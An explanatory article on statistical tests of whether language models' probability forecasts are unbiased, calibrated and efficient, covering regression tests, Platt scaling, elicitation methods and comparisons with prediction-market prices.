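# Testing Whether Language Models' Probability Judgments Are Efficient and Unbiased

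## What it means for a probability to be unbiased and efficient

Tests of forecast rationality check statistically whether a forecaster made good use of the information it had. Economists developed them from the 1960s on for predictions of prices and national output. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can give a probability for almost any event. A single probability is hard to fault. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since dry days should follow 30% of such forecasts. Faults show up only across many forecasts, as a predictable pattern in the errors.

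### One condition and two consequences

Write Y for the outcome, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Write p for the stated probability, meaning the number that the forecaster gives in words, and I for the information set, meaning everything the forecaster had available when it gave that number. The forecast error is Y − p. All the tests check some part of one condition:

E[Y − p | I] = 0

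E stands for an average over many occasions, and the vertical bar means "given". The forecaster's errors should average zero across all the occasions on which it had the same information. Because the average of ones and zeros is the frequency of the ones, p must equal the true probability of the event given I. A forecaster that knows only the local climate can satisfy this condition all year while giving nearly the same probability every day, so p need not be very informative.

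Let W be any quantity the forecaster could have computed from its information I, such as yesterday's temperature, the length of the question, or the probability p itself. Once I is fixed, W is a constant and comes outside the average, so E[W(Y − p) | I] = W × E[Y − p | I] = 0. Averaging over all occasions gives E[W(Y − p)] = 0, so nothing in the information set can predict the error. If a tester finds a W that does predict it, the forecaster had useful information and did not make good use of it.

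The condition also restricts how a probability may change. Suppose a forecaster gives p₁ on Monday with information I₁, and p₂ on Tuesday with information I₂, which contains all of I₁ plus some news. If both probabilities meet the condition, then p₁ = E[Y | I₁] and p₂ = E[Y | I₂]. The law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability, says that averaging a better-informed expectation over the news that might arrive gives back the less-informed one:

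E[p₂ | I₁] = E[ E[Y | I₂] | I₁ ] = E[Y | I₁] = p₁

So the expected value of the revision, p₂ − p₁, is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Denain and Steinhardt explain in *Beliefs Across Time*, a set of lecture notes on forecasting, that a forecaster who expects tomorrow's information to raise the probability on average should have raised it already.

The martingale property requires only that the average expected change in a probability be zero, so a rise can still be more likely than a fall. Suppose a question stands at 90% and resolves tomorrow. The probability has a 90% chance of rising by 10 points and a 10% chance of falling by 90, so the average change is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

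A reasoner can fail a revision test because of a bad starting probability as well as bad updating. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, always expects its own next revision to average zero, whatever probability it starts from. The tests, however, average the revisions that actually occur. If the reasoner starts at 90% on events that occur half the time, its probabilities will fall on average as evidence comes in, and the tests will detect the decline.

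### A rain forecaster and a visible sign

Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, and dark cloud is visible in the west on half of all mornings. It rains on 80% of the days that start with dark cloud and on 20% of the others.

If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. It is also calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time, for every p that it uses (here, only 50%). But it is not efficient, because anyone who can see whether the sky is cloudy can predict its errors, which average +0.3 on cloudy mornings and −0.3 on cloudless ones.

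Another forecaster looks at the sky and gives a 60% chance of rain when there is cloud and 40% when there isn't. This forecaster underreacts, moving only 10 points from the base rate when the cloud warrants 30. The errors, +0.2 and −0.2, still cancel, so the forecasts are unbiased. But they are not calibrated, because rain falls on 80% of the days given a 60% chance. A forecaster who instead says 95% and 5% overreacts.

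| Probability with cloud / without | Unbiased | Calibrated | Efficient | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | yes | yes | no | 0.25 |
| 60% / 40% | yes | no | no | 0.20 |
| 80% / 20% | yes | yes | yes | 0.16 |
| 95% / 5% | yes | no | no | 0.18 |

The three properties differ only in which W the tester may use. For unbiasedness, W is the constant 1. For calibration, it can be any function of the stated probability, and for efficiency, it can be anything in the information set. An efficient forecaster is therefore calibrated, and a calibrated forecaster is unbiased, but neither converse holds.

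The last column holds the Brier score, the average of (Y − p)², where lower is better. In this example no forecaster can get below 0.16, because the cloud doesn't fully predict the rain. Each forecaster's score exceeds 0.16 by the squared gap between the stated probability and the warranted one, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for the forecaster who ignores the sky and 0.2² = 0.04 for the one who underreacts. So the uncalibrated 60/40 forecaster and the overreactor both score better than the calibrated 50/50 one. A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster could have done better, since 0.20 might be a poor score on an easy question or the best possible score on a hard one.

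Probabilities are an awkward scale for measuring reactions to evidence, so researchers often convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the old log-odds to get the new log-odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears when the event happens as when it does not. Here the cloud precedes 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, a ratio of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Starting from 50%, where the log-odds are 0, a full response to the cloud moves the forecast to 1.39, or 80%. The underreacting forecaster moves to 0.41 and the overreacting one to 2.94, more than twice as far as it should. The scale also shows that going from 98% to 99% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 67%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite amount of evidence can shift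 them.

The same forecasters show why tests of revisions need care. Denain and Steinhardt write that well-calibrated beliefs must be a martingale, which is true if the forecaster forgets nothing. Suppose one forecaster sees the cloud on Monday morning, says 80% or 20% about that evening, and by noon has forgotten the cloud and says 50%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the revisions are perfectly predictable, because every 80% falls by 30 points and every 20% rises by 30. The martingale result requires I₂ to contain I₁, and here it doesn't because the forecaster has forgotten the cloud.

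Underreaction can also pass a crude version of the test that checks only whether the average revision is zero. Suppose the 60/40 forecaster starts at 50% the night before. In the morning, the forecast rises or falls by 10 points with equal frequency, so the average revision is zero. The fault appears only if the forecaster later catches up with what the cloud implied, moving from 50% to 60% to 80% or from 50% to 40% to 20%. The second revision then goes in the same direction as the first.

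Efficiency also differs from coherence, which means that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured coherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's stated probabilities. This profit can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. They point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. All four rain forecasters are coherent too, provided that each one's probabilities of rain and dry weather add up to 1. Across the fifteen models they tested, the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216.

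### Muth, Mincer and Zarnowitz, Nordhaus

The idea that expectations should not waste information entered economics as a theory of markets. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, started from two findings about business surveys. Expectations averaged across an industry were as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, but they generally understated the changes that later took place. Muth proposed that expectations tend to be distributed, for a given information set, around the prediction of the relevant economic theory, and called such expectations "rational". He meant this as a description, not a claim that firms solve equations or that any one firm predicts perfectly. He also modeled departures from the hypothesis by multiplying the weight on the latest shock by a factor, which is above one for people who make too much of current events and below one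 for people who make too little. Economists now call these cases overreaction and underreaction.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, turned the idea into a test by regressing outcomes on forecasts. Most of the American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963 that they examined failed, largely because the forecasters had underestimated consumption and gross national product. Mincer and Zarnowitz called forecasts efficient if their errors were uncorrelated with the forecasts, so a forecaster who says 50% every day would qualify, because a constant is uncorrelated with everything. Economists now usually define efficiency more broadly and also test whether the errors are correlated with other available information, as Pedersen (2024) does in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*.

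Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called successive forecasts of the same event weakly efficient if neither their errors nor new revisions correlate with past revisions. He argued in the working-paper version (Nordhaus, 1985) that following forecasts of one event can give a more powerful test than comparing forecasts of different events. In the macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts he collected, 50 of 51 tests showed positively correlated revisions. Upward revisions tended to follow other upward revisions, as when a forecaster raises the chance of rain from 50% to 60% and then to 80%.

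Later economists combined the two approaches and asked whether forecast revisions predict forecast errors. The evidence on people remains mixed. *Forecasting*, a long survey of the field (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), cites some studies that find overreaction and others that find underreaction. It warns that the answer can depend on choices such as which version of the official data the tester treats as the truth.

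### Knowing what the forecaster knew

To show that a forecaster wasted a piece of information, a tester has to know that the forecaster had it. With people, the tester often has to guess. Muth pointed out that the average expectation in a market is the same whether every firm gives too little weight to the latest news or all the firms weigh it properly but some receive it a period late. A tester can't distinguish these two cases from the data alone.

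Pedersen tested forecasts of US growth that 283 economists reported to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. The economists' methods were private, so it was not obvious which variables to check the errors against. Pedersen chose two predictions available to everyone, one from a published survey of professional forecasters and one from a simple statistical model of past growth. That choice is reasonable, but it makes a passing result hard to interpret, because the economists may have failed to use information that Pedersen did not include.

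The tester does not need to know everything in the information set, because the derivation above works for any W in it. Petropoulos and colleagues also note that testing efficiency does not require full information. But when several people each have a different piece of the evidence, their average forecast can fail the standard test even if each person uses their piece well.

Someone testing a language model writes the prompt, the text that the model receives, and so knows for certain some of what is in its information set. Andrews and Sarkar gave each model sixty days of a stock's returns, withheld the company's name, and asked about each event in a separate session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, put a dated snapshot of US economic data into each prompt. Its matching evidence from household surveys was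 only observational and did not control for other differences between respondents. An experimenter can also vary the information. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a model to predict individual finance chiefs' survey answers, and found that the predictions improved steadily as the prompt included more of each person's past answers. Subjects' time is also not a constraint with models. Andrews (2026) observes in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers can generate test problems and collect models' responses cheaply and in large numbers, whereas relying on human subjects would limit the size of the test.

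Revisions benefit even more, because the later prompt can repeat the earlier one and add a sentence, which makes I₂ contain I₁ by construction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for the earlier and later probabilities in separate calls. The new information was a single sentence that human annotators had marked as making a hypothesis more or less likely. All 15 model configurations moved their probabilities in the marked direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Jhang drew no conclusion about underreaction or overreaction, because the annotators had recorded only directions and nobody knew how far a rational reader should have moved.

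*Fake Date Tests* (2026), on macroeconomic forecasting, treats each forecast as the product of the prompt and the information in the model's training data. A recent model asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006, using only what was available in 2002, may just recall the answer, because telling it to ignore later data does not remove that data. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem for their main model by using dates from August 15, 2025 onward, after the model's release on August 5. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that prediction-market prices may also reach a model through its training data or a search tool, in which case a model that copies the market will look as good as the market.

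Leaks of this kind can make a passing result uninformative, because a model that remembers every outcome makes no errors to predict. A failure still shows inefficiency, because if the model's errors correlate with something in the prompt, it didn't make full use of that information, regardless of what else it knew.

### Getting a probability out of a model

Economists mostly take the number a human forecaster writes down as the forecast. Researchers can get a probability from a language model in several ways, and the probabilities can differ enough to change a test's result. Andrews and Sarkar caution that a model's responses may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense.

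The obvious way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of conditional statements, notes that this lets the model reason before giving a number and doesn't require access to its internals. But the numbers tend to be coarse. Jhang cites earlier work in which stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five. This makes updates hard to study, since a model that starts at 100% can't become more confident when it sees supporting evidence. The response scale can make the answers even coarser. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used a ten-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", on which 1% and 4% get the same rating.

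The form of the question also affects the results. When Jhang asked for five candidate probabilities with weights instead of a single number, the share of answers at the extremes fell in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The measured response to the new sentence usually shrank as well, in one case by 13.7 points. A tester could easily mistake some of this shrinkage for underreaction by the model.

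Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of the number it states. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the answer is "Paris", the probability of "Paris" can serve as a measure of confidence. For longer answers, researchers have to combine the probabilities of several tokens, for instance by averaging them. However, token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those particular words at that point, not how likely the answer is to be true.

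In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured token probabilities for five models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, below the models' actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 model and question-set combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. Because the same model giving the same answers can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the preceding text, anyone who reports a bias in token probabilities has to say what that text was.

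A hybrid method asks the model for a confidence percentage and reads the token probabilities of its possible replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) did this for each reply from 0% to 100%. This gives the full distribution from which an ordinary answer is a single draw.

That distribution is useful because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 70% on one occasion and 90% on the next. Repeating the question and averaging the replies removes much of this variation. It also improves the score, because for any set of replies to one question, the average of their Brier scores equals the Brier score of the average reply plus the variance of the replies. If the replies are 70% and 90% and the event happens, the separate scores are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, while the averaged reply of 80% scores 0.04. *AIA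 Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, found that relying on one forecast per question gave highly variable performance even across 1,610 questions. However, averaging changes what is being tested, because a user who asks once gets a single reply that includes the random variation. This variation can also cause false findings about revisions.

Instead of asking a model for probabilities, some researchers ask it many times for its single best guess and count how often each guess comes up. These counts can be a very poor measure of the model's uncertainty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared this method with asking for a full distribution, using the destinations of air travellers from Indianapolis. In 300 calls for a single destination, the model named only two, while one call for a full distribution produced 35. A model that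 gives Orlando a 12% chance and every other destination less may still answer "Orlando" nearly every time.

The remaining method uses a second model to estimate the first model's beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, wanted to track a model's opinion through a long piece of written reasoning, where most steps contain no number. They had a judge model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the steps and assign each a belief between 0 and 1. They preferred this to stated or token probabilities, which they considered unreliable guides to a model's real degree of belief, and they specified that it measures the belief expressed in the text, not an internal state. The result is probably close to what a human reader would take away, but it also depends on the judge's habits. If the judge reads confident prose as near-certainty, a change of tone between the first paragraph and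 the last will count as a revision. He and colleagues got consistent results with several judges, which makes a quirk of one judge an unlikely explanation but cannot rule out a habit that all of them share.

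## Do a model's probabilities improve when they are rescaled?

The simplest test of a set of probabilities uses only the probabilities and the outcomes. If a formula can improve the stated probabilities without any other information, then their errors were predictable from the probabilities themselves, and the forecaster was not calibrated.

### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression fits a straight line to outcomes plotted against forecasts:

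Y = a + bp + error

If the forecaster is calibrated, the line has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. The tester estimates both numbers and checks whether they differ from 0 and 1 by more than chance would explain.

The 60/40 rain forecaster should have said 80% and 20%. When the forecast rises by 20 points, the frequency of rain rises by 60, so the slope is 3. The line passes through 80% at a forecast of 60%, so the intercept is 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = −1. The corrected forecast, −1 + 3p, turns 60% into 80% and 40% into 20%. For the forecaster who says 95% and 5%, the slope is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the intercept is about 0.17.

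A slope above 1 therefore means that the forecasts are too close to the point that the correction leaves unchanged, and a slope below 1 means that they are too far from it. At that point p = a + bp, so p = a/(1 − b). For the 60/40 forecaster this is −1/(1 − 3) = 0.5, or 50%, but it can be elsewhere. Suppose someone forecasts 20% and 30% for events that happen 10% and 40% of the time, respectively. The slope is again 3, but the intercept is −0.5 and the unchanged point is 25%. The correction therefore raises the 30% forecast to 40%, which is closer to 50%.

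The regression also shows how much of a Brier score rescaling could remove:

Brier score = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of p + remainder

No straight-line correction can reduce the remainder. For the 60/40 forecaster, the average error is 0, the variance of the forecasts is 0.1² = 0.01, and the remainder is 0.16, so the score is 0 + 4 × 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.20. Rescaling can't help the forecaster who says 50% every day, because those forecasts have no variance, even though this forecaster wastes the most information.

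A straight line can produce impossible probabilities. If the 60/40 forecaster one day said 70%, the formula −1 + 3p would give 110%. Machine-learning researchers usually avoid this by fitting the line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of stated probability

They call this Platt scaling, after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999 for an older kind of classifier. They choose a and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. With a = 0 and b = 1, the probabilities don't change. For the 60/40 forecaster, a is 0 and b is 1.39/0.41, or about 3.4. For the 95/5 forecaster, b is about 0.47.

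As long as the slope is positive, rescaling never changes the order of the forecasts. If a model gives a coup a lower probability than an election upset, the coup's probability will still be lower after rescaling. Researchers score this ordering by the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Rescaling can't improve this score, though it can bring the probabilities closer to how often the events actually happen.

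### What rescaling does to recent models

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. They tested seven model configurations. Three, called Ibis0, were versions of the open model Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities, and the other four had no special training for the task. The researchers then rescaled the probabilities from all seven using Platt scaling.

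| Model | Brier score as stated | Brier score rescaled | Ranking as stated | Ranking rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.3336 | 0.2315 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.2973 | 0.2148 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.2879 | 0.2055 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2772 | 0.1997 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.1933 | 0.1920 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
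| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.2069 | 0.2062 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.1771 | 0.1706 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

Half of the hypotheses were true, so a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. The stated probabilities of all four untrained configurations scored worse than that. Rescaling lowered their scores by 0.077 to 0.102, which made all four better than the constant 50%. It barely changed how they ranked the hypotheses, and did so only because the researchers fitted separate corrections to different groups of questions. So the models could already tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones quite well, but their stated probabilities were poorly scaled.

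Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too low, not that they were too close to 50%. The design of the test probably explains some of this. The original databases contained unequal numbers of true and false hypotheses, and the researchers balanced them. Suppose that only 10% of the hypotheses in a database are true, and a researcher gets an even split by making each true hypothesis nine times as likely to be picked as each false one. A hypothesis with a 20% probability of being true in the database has odds of 1 to 4. In the balanced test, its odds are 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. Balancing multiplies the odds of every hypothesis by the same factor, so it changes the intercept of the log-odds line but not the slope.

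A model that gave such a hypothesis 20% would fail the test badly without misjudging any evidence, because nobody had told it about the balancing. But this missing information can't explain the whole failure. When the researchers instructed the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the rankings got worse. Still, the improvement of 0.077 to 0.102 is best read as an upper limit on what the models lost by misusing the information they had.

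Questions about real events are less prone to this problem because nobody balances them by outcome. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted a version of Platt scaling on questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. Rescaling lowered Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Its ranking score stayed at 0.723.

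The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% also rose, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Stretching or squeezing the forecasts around 50% can't change this share, because it never moves a forecast across 50%. So at least part of the correction must have been a shift, as with the biological hypotheses.

### Training a model to forecast

Rescaling helped the trained models in the biology study much less, by 0.001 to 0.007, because their probabilities needed little correction. Two of them were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward was 1 − (p − Y)², so the model did best on average by stating the probability that the evidence warranted. The classifier, which output a number instead of words, was trained with a different score that had the same property.

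When Qwen3 answered immediately, rescaling its probabilities with two fitted numbers gave most of the benefit of training. Training lowered the Brier score by 0.140, and rescaling alone lowered it by 0.102. The rest came mostly from better ranking, which rescaling can't provide. Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two branches of biology and tested it on a third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. They note that every branch had the same even split of true and false hypotheses, which may be why calibration carried over.

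Training on news and current events gives similar results. Dai and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained on forecasting questions. Its calibration error was 0.084, compared with 0.164 for the original model and 0.094 for the original model after rescaling. The rescaled original had a better Brier score than the trained model (0.151 against 0.157), but the trained model ranked events better. For the larger Qwen3-32B, a trained version called Future-as-a-label-32B beat rescaling on both calibration error and Brier score.

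Rescaling further reduced the calibration error of one trained model, OpenForecaster, to 0.059, but raised that of the other, Future-as-a-label, from 0.046 to 0.061. One reason may be that Dai and colleagues applied the formula to the stated probability instead of its log-odds. In that form, no choice of a and b leaves every forecast unchanged, so rescaling changes some forecasts even when the model needs no correction.

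### Fitting and scoring on different questions

Platt scaling in its log-odds form can leave every forecast unchanged, so on the questions used for fitting, it never does worse than the original forecasts by the measure it optimizes, even if those forecasts were perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each of 20 tosses of a fair coin, and 13 come up heads. Changing the forecasts to 65% fits those tosses best and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2275. On new tosses, a 65% forecast scores 0.2725 on average, which is worse than the original 0.25.

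The standard remedy is to fit the correction on some questions and score it on others. Igoe and colleagues split the questions in each branch of biology into random halves and corrected each half with numbers fitted on the other. Dai and colleagues split by date, which is closer to what a user would face, since a user has only past questions to learn from. A correction tested either way can still fail on a different kind of question. When Dai and colleagues applied their correction, fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket, to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, it made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse. The calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.148 and the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Training didn't reliably solve this problem either, as Future-as-a-label had a calibration error of 0.159 on the same questions.

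Separating questions is also difficult because different questions can be about nearly the same thing. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that searches the web before answering. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark that draws on prediction markets and published data series. The test's 791 outcomes came from only 355 distinct questions, because the same question can have several forecast dates and several resolution dates. To correct the forecast for each outcome, Murphy used all the other outcomes, including those for other dates of the same question, and he warns that this may make the results too optimistic.

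Related questions also make an estimate look more precise than it is. If n forecast errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Some of Murphy's questions asked whether it would be warmer at a French weather station on a later date than on the forecast date. Temperatures at these stations had an average correlation of 0.93. If the forecast errors were as closely related, 20 stations would be worth about 1.07 independent questions. The errors are probably less correlated than the temperatures, which all follow the seasons, but even at a correlation of 0.5 the 20 stations would be worth only about 1.9.

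A tester can allow for this by resampling. The usual bootstrap draws a random sample of questions from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this many times and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. If questions come in related groups, the tester should draw whole groups instead. Murphy drew whole groups for some comparisons, keeping all the resolution dates of a question together, but drew single outcomes when comparing his system with outside ones. The same caution applies to the estimated slope and intercept. A slope of 1.3 from 800 outcomes might be strong evidence that the forecasts are too timid, or it might reflect one unusually warm week in France that affected many of the outcomes.

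### Do models hedge toward 50%?

Researchers often say that language models hedge, meaning that they give probabilities too close to 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) repeats this claim from the *AIA Forecaster* report and tries the remedy used there, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by √3 (about 1.73). This turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. If models generally hedge, this rescaling should improve their forecasts.

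Rescaling with a slope of √3 made the forecasts slightly worse. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Yuan and colleagues tested the significance only of differences between their own method and each alternative, so this difference could be due to chance. The result also doesn't rule out mild hedging, because the slope was fixed at √3 rather than fitted. If the Brier score varies with the slope roughly as a parabola, a worse score at 1.73 than at 1 means only that the best slope is below about 1.4.

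The argument for stretching forecasts is better when they are averages. Suppose two runs of a model start from 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each run forecasts 80%, so their average is also 80%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios to get 16 and forecast 94%. The average is too close to 50% even though neither forecast was too close to 50% for the evidence that run found. The original score of 0.1517, however, was for one run per question, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. A single run's forecast includes random variation, which stretching increases. Yuan and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against stretching individual forecasts, but it is little evidence about stretching averages.

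Other evidence on individual forecasts also goes against the claim. Dai and colleagues found the models' stated probabilities overconfident on Metaculus and Polymarket questions. An apparent exception is *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other information and concluded that the leading models converge on "the same hedged predictions". On questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" scored about 0.216, only 0.024 to 0.033 worse. Three of the four models also had training data running past that date and may have seen some of the outcomes.

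That small improvement doesn't show that the models hedge too much, and neither does the strong correlation Li and colleagues found between different models' squared errors (0.62 on average). A model that knows little about a question ought to stay close to the overall frequency. And when an outcome is surprising, different models will all make large errors on that question, whether their forecasts were cautious or bold. Li and colleagues would need a slope above 1 to show that the models were too cautious. They also cite Nel (2025), who found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions.

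Even for one system, the answer may depend on the type of question. Murphy reports that his system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. But the DBnomics questions were the ones about French temperatures, and in the main version of the system a simple formula answered them instead of the language model. It counted how often past days at that time of year had been warmer than the forecast date. The contrast therefore shows how a pooled test can mislead, but it isn't evidence that a language model is underconfident on one subject and overconfident on another.

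Suppose a system gives a probability of 70% for many questions from two sources, and the events happen 80% of the time in one source and 60% in the other. If the sources contribute equally, the events happen 70% of the time overall and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression detects no problem. But the errors are predictable from the source of each question, which is in the system's information set. To detect this, the tester has to add the source to the regression. Murphy did so by giving each source its own intercept on the log-odds scale, with a penalty to limit overfitting. All sources shared one slope, so the correction could shift each source's forecasts up or down but couldn't make one source's forecasts more extreme and another's less extreme. For the system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correction produced no statistically clear improvement overall.

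## Do models waste the information in market prices?

A tester can add another forecast to the regression, just as Murphy added the source of each question. Prediction markets are a convenient place to find such forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 90 cents implies a probability of roughly 90%. If a model's information includes the price, the price should not predict the model's errors.

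### Two regressions on one gap

Write q for the price and p, as before, for the model's stated probability. The tester regresses the model's error on the gap between them:

Y − p = a + c(q − p) + error

For an efficient model that saw the price, a and c are both zero. If the price is 90%, the model's forecast is 70%, and such events happen 88% of the time, the average error is 88 − 70 = 18 points and the gap between the price and the forecast is 90 − 70 = 20 points. If a is zero, then c = 18/20 = 0.9, which means the model should have moved nine-tenths of the way to the price.

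One group of questions can't separate c from a, because a model that is 18 points too low on every question would produce the same numbers. The tester also needs questions where the model's probability is above the price, such as a group with a price of 10%, a model probability of 30% and a frequency of 12%. The error there is −18 and the gap is −20, and a constant bias can't produce errors in opposite directions in the two groups.

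The reverse regression tests whether the model adds anything to the price:

Y − q = a + d(p − q) + error

In the example, the price is 2 points too high and the model is 20 points below it, so d = 0.1. The two slopes add up to 1, because subtracting q − p from both sides of the first equation gives the second. A tester therefore needs only one regression to test both the hypothesis that the gap does not predict the model's errors (c = 0) and the hypothesis that the model adds no information to the price (d = 0). The model in the example wasted most of the information in the price, but a forecaster who already had the price could still improve slightly by using the model's forecast.

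The gain over the price alone is very small, though. The model's Brier score is 0.138 and the price's is 0.106. Combining the two forecasts gives the correct probability, 88%, which scores 0.1056.

Sometimes the scores alone are enough to show waste. If a forecaster saw the price and used everything it had, its errors are uncorrelated with p − q, and expanding the square gives

Brier score of price = Brier score of forecaster + average of (p − q)²

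An efficient forecaster who sees the market price can't do worse than the price, except by chance. This holds even if the price is a bad forecast, since an efficient forecaster would know how much to discount it. So a model that saw the price and reliably scores worse has wasted information, though a model that beats the price may have wasted some too.

If the model never saw the price, a positive c shows only that the traders had information the model lacked or used the same information better.

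The *AIA Forecaster* report tests a system that searches the web, using this regression with no intercept and with both weights restricted to between 0 and 1. On 76 market questions, the system scored 0.075 with the price in its prompt, against 0.097 for the price alone. The weight on the price was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58, so the test found no clear evidence that the system wasted information in the price, but it could easily have missed some waste. Without web search, the same system scored 0.103 with the price in its prompt, which was worse than repeating the price. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets, the weights were 0.67 on the price and 0.33 on the system. The combination scored 0.106, better than either the price (0.111) or the system (0.126).

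### The dispute over ForecastBench

The largest set of forecasts made alongside prices comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these are forecasting crowds rather than markets, so "price" is a loose term. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger say in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models on the main leaderboard receive the market's forecast in their prompts. The market's forecast is usually ten days old by the time the models' forecasts are due.

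In *The Copier Line*, an analyst writing as Dominus (August 2026) examined 423,396 resolved forecasts on these questions. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entry's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Of these entries, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it.

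With 527 tests, some entries will look good or bad by luck. Dominus therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. A single winner would then need a p-value below about 0.0001, so finding no winners is only weak evidence that none exist. Cassi, an automated system from Cassi AI, came closest, beating the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004). Next was the median of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, which beat the market by 0.0173 (p = 0.017).

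Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had already singled out both entries. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it had done so well on the same leaderboard.

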